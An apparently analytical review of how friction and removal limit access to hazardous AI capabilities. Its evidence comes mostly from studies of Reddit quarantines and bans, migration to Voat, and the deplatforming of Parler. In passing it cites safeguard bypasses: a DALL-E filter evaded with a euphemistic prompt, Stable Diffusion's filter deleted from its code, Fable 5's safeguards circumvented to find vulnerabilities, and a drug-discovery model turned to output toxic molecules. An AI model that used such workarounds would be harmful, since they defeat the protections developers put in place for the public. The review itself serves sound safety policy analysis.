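# Friction versus removal as a way to limit access to hazardous AI capabilities

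## What friction and removal mean, and how their effects are measured

AI developers limit access to hazardous capabilities in two broad ways. Friction leaves something available but raises the time, money or skill needed to get it, or the risk of being identified or punished. Removal is meant to make it unavailable from a given source, such as through a ban, a block, a closure or deletion from a model. The hazardous capabilities are mostly ones that could help someone break into computer systems, make a biological or chemical weapon, or produce sexual images of a real person without consent. Most also have legitimate uses. Developers use measures called safeguards to prevent misuse. They train models to refuse, filter requests and answers with smaller models called classifiers, and monitor accounts.

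Much of the evidence on how people respond to friction and removal comes from outside AI. Social networks have hidden some communities and banned others, web hosts have dropped whole sites, and police have shut down illegal services. In several of these cases, researchers measured who stopped, who carried on and who went elsewhere. Their findings are relevant to the dispute over whether making AI misuse harder deters the people who would do serious damage, or mainly those who would have done little harm anyway.

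### From hiding to deleting

Friction and removal lie on one scale. At the mild end, a platform hides content from search, feeds or recommendations without deleting it, which researchers call visibility reduction. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Software scored each new post for toxicity from 0 to 1, and Nextdoor kept posts scoring 0.70 or above out of the newsfeeds of half the members in the trial. Everyone else could still see them. Reddit's "quarantine" is a stronger version that makes a community harder to access and stops promoting it. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) calls this a design friction.

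The closest equivalent in AI is a weaker answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that when a classifier flags a biology question put to Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026, the system passes the question to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology. The user still gets a reply, but from a model that is less useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

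Prices and identity checks add more friction. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of Twitter, which began charging a monthly fee for its API, the interface through which programs use the site, and said this was partly to cut off bots. Similarly, Anthropic bills users for some refused requests, including those its biology classifiers stop, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Someone who keeps rephrasing a request to get past those classifiers pays for each blocked attempt. Identity checks deter misuse more through the risk of being identified than through expense. They also allow developers to offer vetted access, which means fuller capabilities for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions, and the company reviews their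 biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

Bans are a form of deplatforming, the removal of a person, a community or a whole site from the services it depends on. In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 communities in what became known as the Great Ban. AI developers likewise close the accounts of users who break their rules, but this only adds friction for a person who is prepared to register again under another name.

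Closing a service is a blunter measure. Some internet providers block entire piracy sites, so customers lose access to everything on them, not just the offending files. The clearest recent case in AI was partly accidental. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, which required the company to block foreign nationals. A reliable way to verify nationality in real time would have allowed a much narrower measure, but Anthropic had none, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

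At the far end, the material is absent. Platforms match uploads against digital fingerprints of known child abuse images and delete what matches. AI developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for its image generator DALL-E 2. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a standard for success here in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking. Restoring the capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Even the most thorough removal is therefore measured by the resources needed to undo it. They add that partial success, which only makes the capability harder to restore, would still reduce risk.

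Most steps on this scale assume that someone controls access to the model. People can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or alter them outside the developer's control, so the developer can't stop them by banning accounts or closing a service. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, could switch off its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

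### Skill and determination

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), which surveys research on online platforms, concludes that no moderation action works uniformly well across users, outcomes and contexts. In principle, two easily confused traits, skill and determination, account for much of the variation among users. A skilled user has the technical ability to get around a measure or to do without the restricted help. A determined user will spend substantial time or money, or take substantial risks, to get what they want, whatever their skill. The opposite of a determined user is a casual, or opportunistic, one, who acts when it is easy and otherwise gives up or never starts.

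People can have any combination of skill and determination. A professional ransomware developer is skilled and determined. A computer science student who could persuade a chatbot to comply in an evening, but gives up when it refuses, is skilled and casual. Someone set on humiliating a former partner may be unskilled but determined, knowing nothing about software yet opening new accounts for weeks or paying an intermediary who gets past the measure and sells the result. A teenager who asks for a bomb recipe on a dare and stops at the first refusal is neither skilled nor determined.

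A monthly fee will deter the student but not the person who wants to humiliate someone. Technical difficulty may do the reverse, if the student feels like working through it. Once one person gets past a technical barrier, though, others can copy the method. Finding a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold, may take real expertise, but copying one from a website takes none. Anthropic and its partners account for this in a draft scheme for scoring jailbreaks, whose criteria include how much human effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack and how easily a person can obtain the technique.

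Writers on security increasingly treat the traits separately. Zhang (2026) proposes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers describe the adversaries they have in mind by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Technical sophistication and domain knowledge are forms of skill. Financial capacity and time horizon come closest to determination, but not very close, because a person can have money and time without caring enough to spend them.

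Studies of platforms rarely measure users' determination or skill, because platform records mostly show activity. In one of their trials, for example, Grüning and Katsaros grouped members by how often they had visited, whether they had posted and whether they had seen offensive comments. In studies of banned communities, the "core" users are often those who posted most. Heavy posting is some evidence of determination, though it may just reflect free time, and it is almost no evidence of skill. A finding that core users persisted, or that casual ones left, therefore cannot be applied to hackers or biologists without an argument that the same trait explains their behavior.

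### From intention to harm

Anderljung and Hazell gave an early account of the stages at which a measure can interrupt misuse, which they called the Misuse Chain. Someone who intends harm must first acquire the necessary AI and non-AI capabilities. They then carry out the misuse, which causes harm through some route, for example by reaching an audience. Afterwards, others respond by punishing the culprit or changing the rules.

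One of their cases shows why the non-AI part matters. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program, reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. A misuser would still need ingredients and a laboratory to make them, so controls on precursor chemicals and screening by companies that synthesise molecules to order act on the same stage of the chain as a restriction on the software. These measures may also be more reliable than restricting the software, because the two researchers built their program from public data and code.

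Refusals, weaker answers, identity checks, bans and deleted knowledge all work at the capability stage. Hiding a post on a social network works later, by shrinking the audience for something its author has already written. In the Nextdoor trial, the filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but Grüning and Katsaros found no significant effect on thirteen further measures, including how often members visited and how many offensive posts they wrote. Evidence about hidden posts is a poor guide to what a weaker answer from an AI model will do, because the weaker answer withholds something the misuser needs.

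The effect of moderation may also depend on whether people know they have been moderated. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in which deleting a comment made its author less likely to post similar ones later, while hiding it had no significant effect. Facebook notified users only when it deleted their comments, so the notice may have contributed as much to the effect as the deletion did.

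The response stage also affects the start of the chain, because a person who expects to be traced may never try. Shah and colleagues include this deterrence in their aim of making access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors. They point out that societies already prevent most deliberate severe harm in both ways, since police intercept some attacks and the threat of prison puts most people off. Jailbreak resistance makes a model difficult to misuse, while an identity check, or a log that ties each output to an account, mainly makes misuse unappealing.

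Some measures serve one of these aims at the expense of another. Shah and colleagues suggest that a developer who detects misuse could switch the user to a weaker model and keep gathering data on what malicious users do, provided that the weaker model cannot do large-scale harm and the users do not react to the switch. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when it has blocked a request and sent it to another model. This is fairer to the honest majority, but it also alerts misusers, who can then rephrase the request or go elsewhere.

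Acting early in the chain has a cost. A developer at the capability stage usually knows less about what the user intends than a platform or the police will know later, and so blocks more innocent people. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose weighing it as a product of two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
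- Targetedness ratio = (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The larger the product, the stronger the case for the measure. They mention an OpenAI classifier for AI-written text that correctly flagged 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 2.9 for the first part of its targetedness ratio, which they thought might not be good enough. Filters on image generators were even less precise. DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing a campaign in a funny hat, but a user who wanted gore could get around the filter by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

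A high enough value ratio can justify a badly targeted measure, at least for a while. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic. Two months later it retrained the classifier, and about 85% fewer biology questions fell back to the weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

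Anderljung and Hazell also argue that a restriction is useful even if some rogue actors can train their own models, because it reduces the number of people capable of causing harm. This is the main argument for friction. The size of the benefit depends on which people give up, and developers' usual tests do not measure that. Testers who attack a model on the developer's behalf can measure how hard it is to get dangerous help, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Finding out who gives up requires observing what people do when they meet the barrier.

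### Estimating an effect

The simplest method is to compare behaviour before and after a measure, but the comparison is misleading whenever something else changes at the same time. Researchers therefore often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

In an invented example, a forum introduces an identity check, and abusive posts fall from 1,000 a week to 600. Over the same weeks, a similar forum without a check goes from 1,000 to 800, perhaps because a heated election has ended. The estimated effect of the check is (600 − 1,000) − (800 − 1,000) = −200, or 200 fewer abusive posts a week rather than 400. This estimate assumes that abusive posts would have changed by the same amount on both forums without the check. Researchers can make that assumption plausible by showing that the forums followed similar trends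 beforehand, but they cannot prove it. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) applies this method to a mass ban on Reddit to separate the ban's effect from platform-wide trends.

A randomised trial makes the assumption much safer because chance decides who is in which group. In the earlier of the two Nextdoor trials, run in 2022, the filter hid only comments that a member had already reported. Average views of offensive comments fell from 2.294 to 2.070 among members with the filter and rose from 2.251 to 2.354 among those without it. The difference between these changes is −0.327. The change in the filtered group alone was −0.224, which misses nearly a third of the effect.

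Even a careful comparison goes wrong if it covers only the platform that acted, usually because of displacement, the move of blocked users or activity to another venue, tool or method. Suppose that in the invented example 100 of the 800 abusive posts on the comparison forum came from people who had left because of the identity check. Without the check, each forum would have had 700 abusive posts that week. With it, they had 600 and 800, so the total was 1,400 either way, but the calculation attributed a reduction of 200 posts to the check.

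Real studies run into the same difficulty. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) contrasts research in which deplatforming "works" within a particular site with research in which it backfired or proved ineffective, and notes that some people end up active on mainstream and fringe platforms at once. With AI, blocked users may turn to a rival's model, and blocking help that is freely available elsewhere prevents very little. Fable 5 was suspended after a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same ones. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it was right to test how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, which is the criterion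 its draft scoring scheme puts first. A related measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with a model than without it.

Counting accounts is another way to go wrong. After the Great Ban, as *The Great Ban* (2024) reports, a considerable share of toxic users abandoned Reddit, and those who stayed posted much less and were modestly less toxic on the whole. About 5% of all users, however, became markedly more toxic. A tally of departures would record a success and leave them out. (Toxicity is itself only a stand-in for harm, though a closer one than the number of accounts.)

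Some people also move elsewhere and disappear from the data. Some researchers tracked users banned from Twitter by looking for accounts with the same handle on Gab, a fringe network. This method can't distinguish people who chose a new handle from people who gave up, and those who make the effort to hide their move are probably not a random sample. People who respond to a refusal by downloading an open-weight model and running it at home are even harder to find.

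### Why fewer users need not mean much less harm

The share of users a safeguard stops can differ greatly from the share of harm it prevents. In another invented example, 1,000 casual users cause 1 unit of harm each and 10 skilled, determined users cause 100 each, for a total of 2,000 units. A new safeguard adds friction that stops 80% of the casual users and 10% of the determined ones, leaving 200 casual users and 9 determined ones.

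| | People still causing harm | Total harm | Cut in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,010 | 2,000 | – |
| With friction | 209 | 1,100 | 45% |
| With friction, if half of the stopped casual users succeed elsewhere | 609 | 1,500 | 25% |

The developer sees active users fall by 79% in both of the lower rows, because the 400 who succeed elsewhere do so out of its sight. In general, the cut in harm is the sum over all groups of

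share of total harm × share stopped × share of those stopped who do not succeed elsewhere.

Each group accounts for half the harm here, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 without displacement. Displacement halves the casual group's term from 0.4 to 0.2, which lowers the total to 0.25.

The result depends heavily on the small group. If each of the ten caused 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the same friction would cut total harm by only 16%, even with no displacement. At the original 100 units each, stopping two more of the ten would prevent as much harm as stopping the 200 remaining casual users. The ten make up less than 1% of the population, so a random sample of 200 users would contain about two of them. A study of ordinary size can therefore estimate friction's effect on casual users quite well, but it provides almost no information about the effect on the people who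 cause half the harm.

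## Reddit: hiding a community, then banning it

r/The_Donald, a Reddit community for supporters of Donald Trump, met friction first and removal later, so researchers could follow many of the same people through both. (Reddit's communities are called subreddits, and their names start with "r/".) It opened in June 2015 and had more than 750,000 subscribers when Reddit first acted against it, after repeated reports that members were inciting violence. Reddit quarantined it in June 2019, restricted posting in February 2020 and banned it in June 2020.

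### What each step changed for a visitor

After Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald on June 26, 2019, anyone could still read and post there, but visitors first had to click through a screen warning of offensive content. Reddit also removed the community from its search results, recommendations and r/all, a page of the most popular posts across the site. Newcomers had to know the address or find it through an outside search engine. *Reddit quarantined* (Copland, 2020) reports that quarantined communities also disappeared from their own subscribers' feeds until the subscribers noticed and added them back. Other researchers mention only removal from non-subscribers' feeds.

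On February 26, 2020, Reddit removed several of the community's moderators and let only approved users start new discussions. Everyone else could still read and comment on existing ones. With little new to comment on, members stopped taking part within weeks, and many moved to thedonald.win, a site members had set up. The restriction therefore had nearly the same effect as a removal.

Reddit banned the community on June 29, 2020, making its contents inaccessible, but the community had already been inactive for weeks. Evidence on the effects of a ban therefore has to come from communities that were still active when Reddit closed them.

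### Fewer newcomers, the same language

Reddit used quarantines to stop people from stumbling on offensive material, and hoped that members would behave better to have the quarantine lifted. Chandrasekharan and colleagues tested whether quarantines achieved these aims on r/The_Donald and on r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist community with more than 250,000 subscribers that Reddit quarantined in September 2018. They collected over 85 million posts from these two communities and 200 comparison communities, covering six months on either side of each quarantine. Their main method, interrupted time series, projects the trend from before the quarantine into the period after it and compares that projection with what happened.

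The number of people posting for the first time fell by 79.5% in r/TheRedPill and by 58% in r/The_Donald. Some observers had expected an increase, because publicity about a forbidden community can attract visitors. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also tracked about 1,300 misogynistic terms in r/TheRedPill and 100 racist terms in r/The_Donald, and found no significant effect on the use of either. Shen and Rosé (2022), in *A Tale of Two Subreddits*, likewise found that quarantines had a limited effect on political language in r/The_Donald and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse, which they attributed to entrenched norms.

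We would expect this pattern from a measure that makes a community harder to find, because newcomers mostly arrive through search, recommendations and popular posts, while members already know where to go. Losing newcomers shrinks a community slowly. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, 2% of whom leave each month, and 200 people join each month. A 58% cut in arrivals leaves 84 joining. After six months the forum still has about 9,340 members, although it will eventually shrink to about 4,200, where monthly departures equal arrivals. A six-month study would therefore find a large drop in new members but little change in total membership.

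The two headline percentages probably overstate the effect of the quarantines. The number of new posters also fell significantly in 89 of the 100 communities used as a comparison for r/TheRedPill and in 63 of the 100 used for r/The_Donald, with average falls of roughly 30% to 40%. Chandrasekharan and colleagues showed that the fall was larger in the quarantined communities, but they did not subtract the general fall from the headline figures. Subtracting it might also be wrong, because they chose comparison communities where members of the quarantined ones posted, and the quarantines may have reduced the number of new posters there too.

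Total posting is harder to explain, because it fell by 52% in r/TheRedPill but did not fall in r/The_Donald. Copland found that posting roughly halved in r/Braincels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, and in r/TheRedPill, where it fell from 38,344 posts in the two months before the quarantine to 18,409 in the two months after. The share of posts containing misogynistic terms barely changed in either forum. A slow loss of newcomers cannot halve activity within two months, so existing members must have been posting less, at least on Reddit.

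Some of them may have gone elsewhere. Eleven days after the quarantine, r/TheRedPill's moderators set up an automatic message at the top of every discussion, directing readers to an outside forum they also ran. Chandrasekharan and colleagues had looked for official calls to migrate and found none, apparently because they checked announcements pinned to the community's front page but not comments pinned under each post. Copland had no data on how many people followed the advice. r/Braincels had no similar organised response, and some of its members were pleased that the quarantine would keep outsiders away.

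Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon has already found the chatbot, so friction's effect on existing users is more relevant.

### Whether the core users gave up

*Make Reddit Great Again* (Trujillo and Cresci, 2022), a study of over 15 million posts, seems to contradict the idea that committed users are immune to a quarantine. Trujillo and Cresci defined core users of r/The_Donald as those who had posted there in every one of the 30 weeks before its quarantine. These 2,239 people were about 1% of everyone who posted during the study, but they wrote 3.3 million of the 11.4 million comments made in the 60 weeks around the quarantine. Trujillo and Cresci used earlier activity to forecast how many comments users would have made without the quarantine. In the 30 weeks after it, comments were 10.7% below the forecast for the whole community and 27% below it for core users.

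Chandrasekharan and colleagues had found no fall in activity on r/The_Donald, but they measured the immediate change at the date of the quarantine. Activity rose for about two days, partly because members were discussing the quarantine, and then declined. Trujillo and Cresci detected the decline because they averaged over seven months.

Their forecasts also make it possible to estimate, by subtraction, what happened to everyone outside the core.

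| Change from forecast after the quarantine | Whole community | Core users | Everyone else (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per day | −10.7% | −27% | about −3% |
| People commenting per day | −20.4% | −23% | about −20% |

Core users account for most of the missing comments, but the share of them who dropped out was nearly the same as among other users. The casual users who stayed must have each written more, or those who left had written very little.

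Part of the core users' decline also comes from how Trujillo and Cresci selected them. Everyone in the group had been active every week for 30 weeks. Some would have missed a week in the following months whatever Reddit did, because they got bored or started a new job, and nobody could join the group to replace them. A forecast based on those 30 weeks does not account for this. The rest of the community kept gaining new members, though fewer than before, which hid the loss of existing ones.

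Displacement also explains some of the decline. *One of Many* (Trujillo and Cresci, 2023) tracked each core user's activity across all of Reddit. Half of the accounts, 1,121, went inactive within 65 weeks of the quarantine. Of these, 691 stopped posting, 348 were deleted by their owners, and Reddit suspended the other 82. Most of the exits between the quarantine and the restriction came after thedonald.win opened. In the month after its launch, more people deleted their accounts than abandoned them, the reverse of the usual pattern. Deleting an account is deliberate, so at least some of these people were probably leaving for the new site rather than losing interest.

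The quarantine may still have discouraged some committed members, but the 27% is an upper estimate of the share of comments that discouragement prevented. The true share may be much lower.

The restriction had a larger effect than the quarantine. The median core user made 1,051 posts on Reddit in the 30 weeks before the quarantine, 711 in the 30 weeks after it and 51 in the 30 weeks after the restriction. Some of that last drop came from the loss of r/The_Donald, where many core users had done most of their posting. The effects on their activity in other communities were more mixed. The number of new discussions they started there was 33% below forecast after the restriction and practically unchanged after the quarantine. Their comments there fell by 18% after the quarantine but by only 7% after the restriction, and the 7% drop could be chance.

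Individual reactions varied widely. After the quarantine, 72% of core users posted less, and after both measures, 89% did. One person went from about 1,400 posts to 10,600 after the quarantine, while another went from 18,000 to 311. Trujillo and Cresci did not try to establish why each person's posting changed, and some of these changes would have happened anyway.

### Whether those who remained got worse

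Trujillo and Cresci's 2022 study also reported that both measures made core users more toxic, which would be a serious drawback, but its figures are less alarming. Within r/The_Donald, the share of core users' comments that software rated severely toxic dropped right after the quarantine, then rose past its old level about six months later. The share had also been rising before the quarantine, and over the whole period it averaged 12.6%, below the forecast of 13.6%. In other communities, the share after the restriction was 9.8%, slightly above the forecast of 9.5%.

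The period after the restriction included the protests over the murder of George Floyd, when political argument on Reddit became more hostile. When Trujillo and Cresci repeated the analysis without those weeks, the share of severely toxic comments was still slightly above forecast, but the median toxicity score was not. Their later study found that the typical core user became slightly less toxic over the two interventions, while a minority became much more toxic. These findings don't support the conclusion that the group as a whole got worse.

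The news that core users shared changed more. Before the quarantine, 67% of the news links they posted outside r/The_Donald went to outlets that a fact-checking site rated in the lower half for accuracy. That share rose to 72% between the quarantine and the restriction, and to 75% after the restriction. Among links to politically classified outlets, the share going to right-leaning ones rose from 51% to 63%. Trujillo and Cresci suggest that isolating a community may push its members toward more extreme positions.

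A simpler explanation is that members kept their habits when they moved to other communities. Before the quarantine, about 73% of news links inside r/The_Donald went to low-accuracy outlets. After the restriction, members who kept posting such links had to do so elsewhere on Reddit, which would raise the share there even if nobody's taste in news had changed. Five users posted 28% of all the links after the restriction, so a few people had a large influence on the totals. The comparison also has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the restriction from the effects of the pandemic and the election in 2020.

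### Banning forums but not their users

The ban of r/The_Donald was part of the Great Ban, which closed communities but left their members' accounts open. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) used the ban to study what people do when they lose a forum but can still use the rest of Reddit. Reddit never published a full list of the banned forums, so they reconstructed a list of the 112 with more than 100 daily users and identified about 189,000 people who had commented in them between January and March 2020. They used 2.1 billion comments to compare these people with other Reddit users before and after the ban.

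The people most dependent on the banned forums wrote about 10% more comments on the rest of Reddit. But people selected for having posted early in the year tend to become less active later. To correct for this, Di Lizia and Shevchenko used the same method to select members of similarly sized forums that Reddit had not banned. Compared with this group, the increase was about 5%. It came from users of left-wing forums, who commented about 15% more, with no increase among users of right-wing forums.

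This looks inconsistent with *The Great Ban*, in which many toxic users left Reddit and those who stayed posted much less. Much of the difference arises because Di Lizia and Shevchenko left out comments in the banned forums, while *The Great Ban* included them. For example, someone who wrote 50 comments a week in a banned forum and 50 elsewhere, and who now writes 55 elsewhere, is writing 10% more outside the banned forum but 45% less in total. The studies still disagree about departures, because Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that users of banned forums were no more likely than others to leave the site.

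They also found that these users wrote about 20% fewer slurs per comment outside the banned forums. The reduction was nearly as large among people commenting on the same post, so it was not mainly due to users moving to politer communities or meeting stricter moderators. It took around ten weeks to develop fully. Di Lizia and Shevchenko think that people had been using the banned forums' language elsewhere on Reddit, and lost the habit once the forums had gone. That explanation fits the gradual change better than a sudden fear of punishment does. It fits less well with the finding that people who had spent most of their time in the banned forums cut their slurs by about the same proportion as occasional visitors. The word list used to count slurs would also miss newly invented insults, though the closures were sudden and gave people little chance to agree on any.

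The communities also did not re-form elsewhere on Reddit. If they had, former members would have replied to one another more often. These replies jumped in the week after the ban, probably because people were discussing it, and then returned to their earlier trend.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko could not follow users to other sites, so they could not tell why right-wing users did not comment more. Those users might have found no substitute on Reddit, found one on another site, or given up that part of their posting. Members of one banned forum, r/gendercritical, tried to move to their own website, which closed in 2025.

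### Who moved to Voat

Voat was a copy of Reddit with very little moderation, and it advertised itself to people whose communities Reddit had banned. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) compared two of these communities in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*. r/fatpeoplehate, banned in 2015, existed to mock fat people and had about 71,000 participants. r/GreatAwakening, banned in 2018, had about 25,000 and was devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of powerful child abusers working against Trump.

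They estimated the number of migrants from the surge in new Voat users after each ban. They then looked for identical usernames on the two sites to find out whether migrants had also left Reddit.

| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit, did not join Voat | 65% | 30% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | about 15% | just under 30% |
| Left Reddit and joined Voat | 4% | 20% |
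| Left Reddit, did not join Voat | about 16% | just over 20% |

(The second and fourth rows are calculated by subtraction from Monti and colleagues' figures.) About a fifth of the first group joined Voat, compared with about half of the second. QAnon followers who stayed on Reddit also sought the closest substitute. Among those with matching usernames, 70% posted in r/The_Donald after the ban, while only 6% of the equivalent r/fatpeoplehate users posted in the similar r/fatlogic.

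Monti and colleagues conclude that mocking fat people was a casual pastime for most participants, whereas QAnon was part of its followers' identity. On this account, people who are more committed to a community are more likely to follow it to another site. This is plausible, but they infer commitment partly from the migration it is supposed to explain. Voat had also changed between the two bans. In 2015 it was tiny, and the rush of arrivals crashed its servers. By 2018 it had many more users and already hosted several QAnon communities, so moving there was easier and more rewarding.

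A better test measures users' commitment before the ban. Among the core users of r/The_Donald, 123 had posted nowhere else on Reddit before the quarantine, and 46% of them stopped posting on the site after the restriction. For the other core users, the figure works out at about 17%. This supports the link between commitment and leaving, although Trujillo and Cresci note that some of the 123 accounts may have been throwaways, whose owners could easily drop them and continue under another name.

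*Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) examined whether members of r/The_Donald and r/fatpeoplehate started posting on a fringe site and, separately, whether they also continued on Reddit. A member's social connection to the community was related only to whether they continued on Reddit. How little else a person does on the old site may be a better predictor of whether they move, since someone with other interests there has a reason to stay. Opening an account on Voat, one of the fringe sites, was free and took minutes, so moving there was a weak test of determination.

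### What happened on the new sites

In both groups that Monti and colleagues followed, members who moved to Voat, identified by matching usernames, generally posted less there than they had on Reddit. However, among QAnon followers who had left Reddit entirely, the most active 1% posted more than before and drove much of the new community's growth. QAnon followers also rebuilt 16.7% of their old network on Voat, compared with under 10% for r/fatpeoplehate.

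They were also more hostile. The average share of toxic comments rose from 28% to 36% among the QAnon followers and from 25% to 35% among the r/fatpeoplehate users. These figures don't include anyone who chose a new username.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar combination in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), which followed r/The_Donald to thedonald.win and r/Incels, another community of involuntarily celibate men, to incels.co. Both new sites had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than the old communities, but signs of toxicity and radicalisation rose among former users of r/The_Donald. A smaller site helps if the harm comes from the volume of abuse or from recruitment, but it helps much less if the harm comes from a few people who might turn violent.

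The newcomers may also have changed Voat for people who had nothing to do with the bans. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied six ordinary Voat communities, on subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures. The communities' average toxicity score doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018 and then levelled off, while the score of Reddit's own funny-pictures community stayed flat. People who had arrived since the latest major ban made up 60% to 80% of active users in most periods. Typically only about 3% of them became prominent, so they seem to have changed these communities through their numbers rather than by taking leading positions.

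Tomašević and colleagues do not claim that the bans caused this. They could not tell who had come from a banned community, and a site with hardly any moderation would attract hostile people anyway. Toxicity also rose gradually, and its turning points differed between communities and did not line up with the bans. Voat's technology community ended up hardly more toxic than Reddit's.

Anything that moved to Voat also reached far fewer people. Voat's funny-pictures community had about 43,000 users over the site's whole life, while Reddit's equivalent averaged about 250,000 a month. A smaller audience limits harms that depend on reach, such as harassment and recruitment, but it would do little to limit the harm from a weapon design, because only one capable person needs to find it.

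## Parler and Kiwi Farms: taking a whole site offline

Reddit could hide or close a community because it ran the servers the community used. The operator of an independent website can keep a full copy of its content and put it back online. Outsiders who want such a site gone have to persuade or compel the companies that provide its services to drop it. Parler, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right, came back after several companies dropped it in January 2021. Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members stalk and harass people, many of them transgender, autistic or disabled, also came back after a larger number of companies dropped it in late 2022.

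### The companies behind a website

Most operators buy services from several companies, and losing one of them can make a site unsafe, hard to find or impossible to reach.

| Service | What it does | Who withdrew it | How an operator can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Supplies the phone app | Apple and Google, from Parler | Send phone users to the website |
| Hosting | Stores the site and sends its pages to visitors | Amazon, from Parler | Rent servers elsewhere or buy some |
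| Domain registration | Ties a web address to the site's servers | The provider of a ".top" address, from Kiwi Farms | Register a new address and tell users |
| DDoS protection | Filters out floods of junk traffic meant to overwhelm the site (distributed denial-of-service attacks) | Cloudflare, DDoS-Guard and DiamWall, from Kiwi Farms | Hire a rival or build a filter |
| Network carriers | Carry traffic between the host and visitors | Zayo and others, from Kiwi Farms | Route traffic through other carriers |

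Each replacement requires money, time or technical work from the operator, so withdrawing a service is removal for the site's visitors but only friction for its operator. Parler needed 45 days to relaunch with another host. Kiwi Farms had more experience of finding replacements. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) report in *No Easy Way Out* that hundreds of hosting providers banned the forum between 2014 and 2019, and that Mastercard, Visa and PayPal cut it off in 2016, without reducing its activity overall. DreamHost stopped registering the forum's address in 2021 but gave the operators 14 days to find another registrar, and the forum carried on as before.

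Losing a supplier causes the most friction when few others offer the same service. Only two organisations issue security certificates for addresses on the dark web, the part of the internet reached through anonymising software. One of them, Harica, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke Kiwi Farms' certificates. It postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out how few alternatives the forum had. The suppliers that are hardest to replace may therefore be the most reluctant to drop a site.

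### Where Parler's users went

Parler had about 2.3 million daily users when Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021, five days after Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol. It returned on February 25. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) examines the weeks Parler was offline, using two panels run by the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track what they do online. The panels covered 76,677 people on desktop computers and 36,028 on phones.

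Most earlier studies counted posts and comments, so they missed people who only read. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted someone as active on any day they visited a site or opened its app. They also tracked ten other fringe networks, including Gab, Rumble and Telegram, which covered many of the places a Parler user might go.

Across the panels, so many people turned to other networks that total fringe use was higher during the shutdown than before it. But the riot was dominating the news and may have drawn in people who had never used Parler. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used difference-in-differences to separate the two effects, comparing 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 who had spent that long on other fringe networks but not on Parler. They matched the groups on demographics and earlier activity.

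| Effect on the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe networks | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| Any fringe network, including Parler | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

(The first two rows do not add up to the third, because someone can visit Parler and Gab on the same day.)

The second row may overstate how many people moved. The people in the comparison group had used other fringe networks in December, and some of them would have lost interest by late January anyway, which would make the Parler users' move to those networks look larger. The third row is more reliable because both groups had been active on some fringe network in December.

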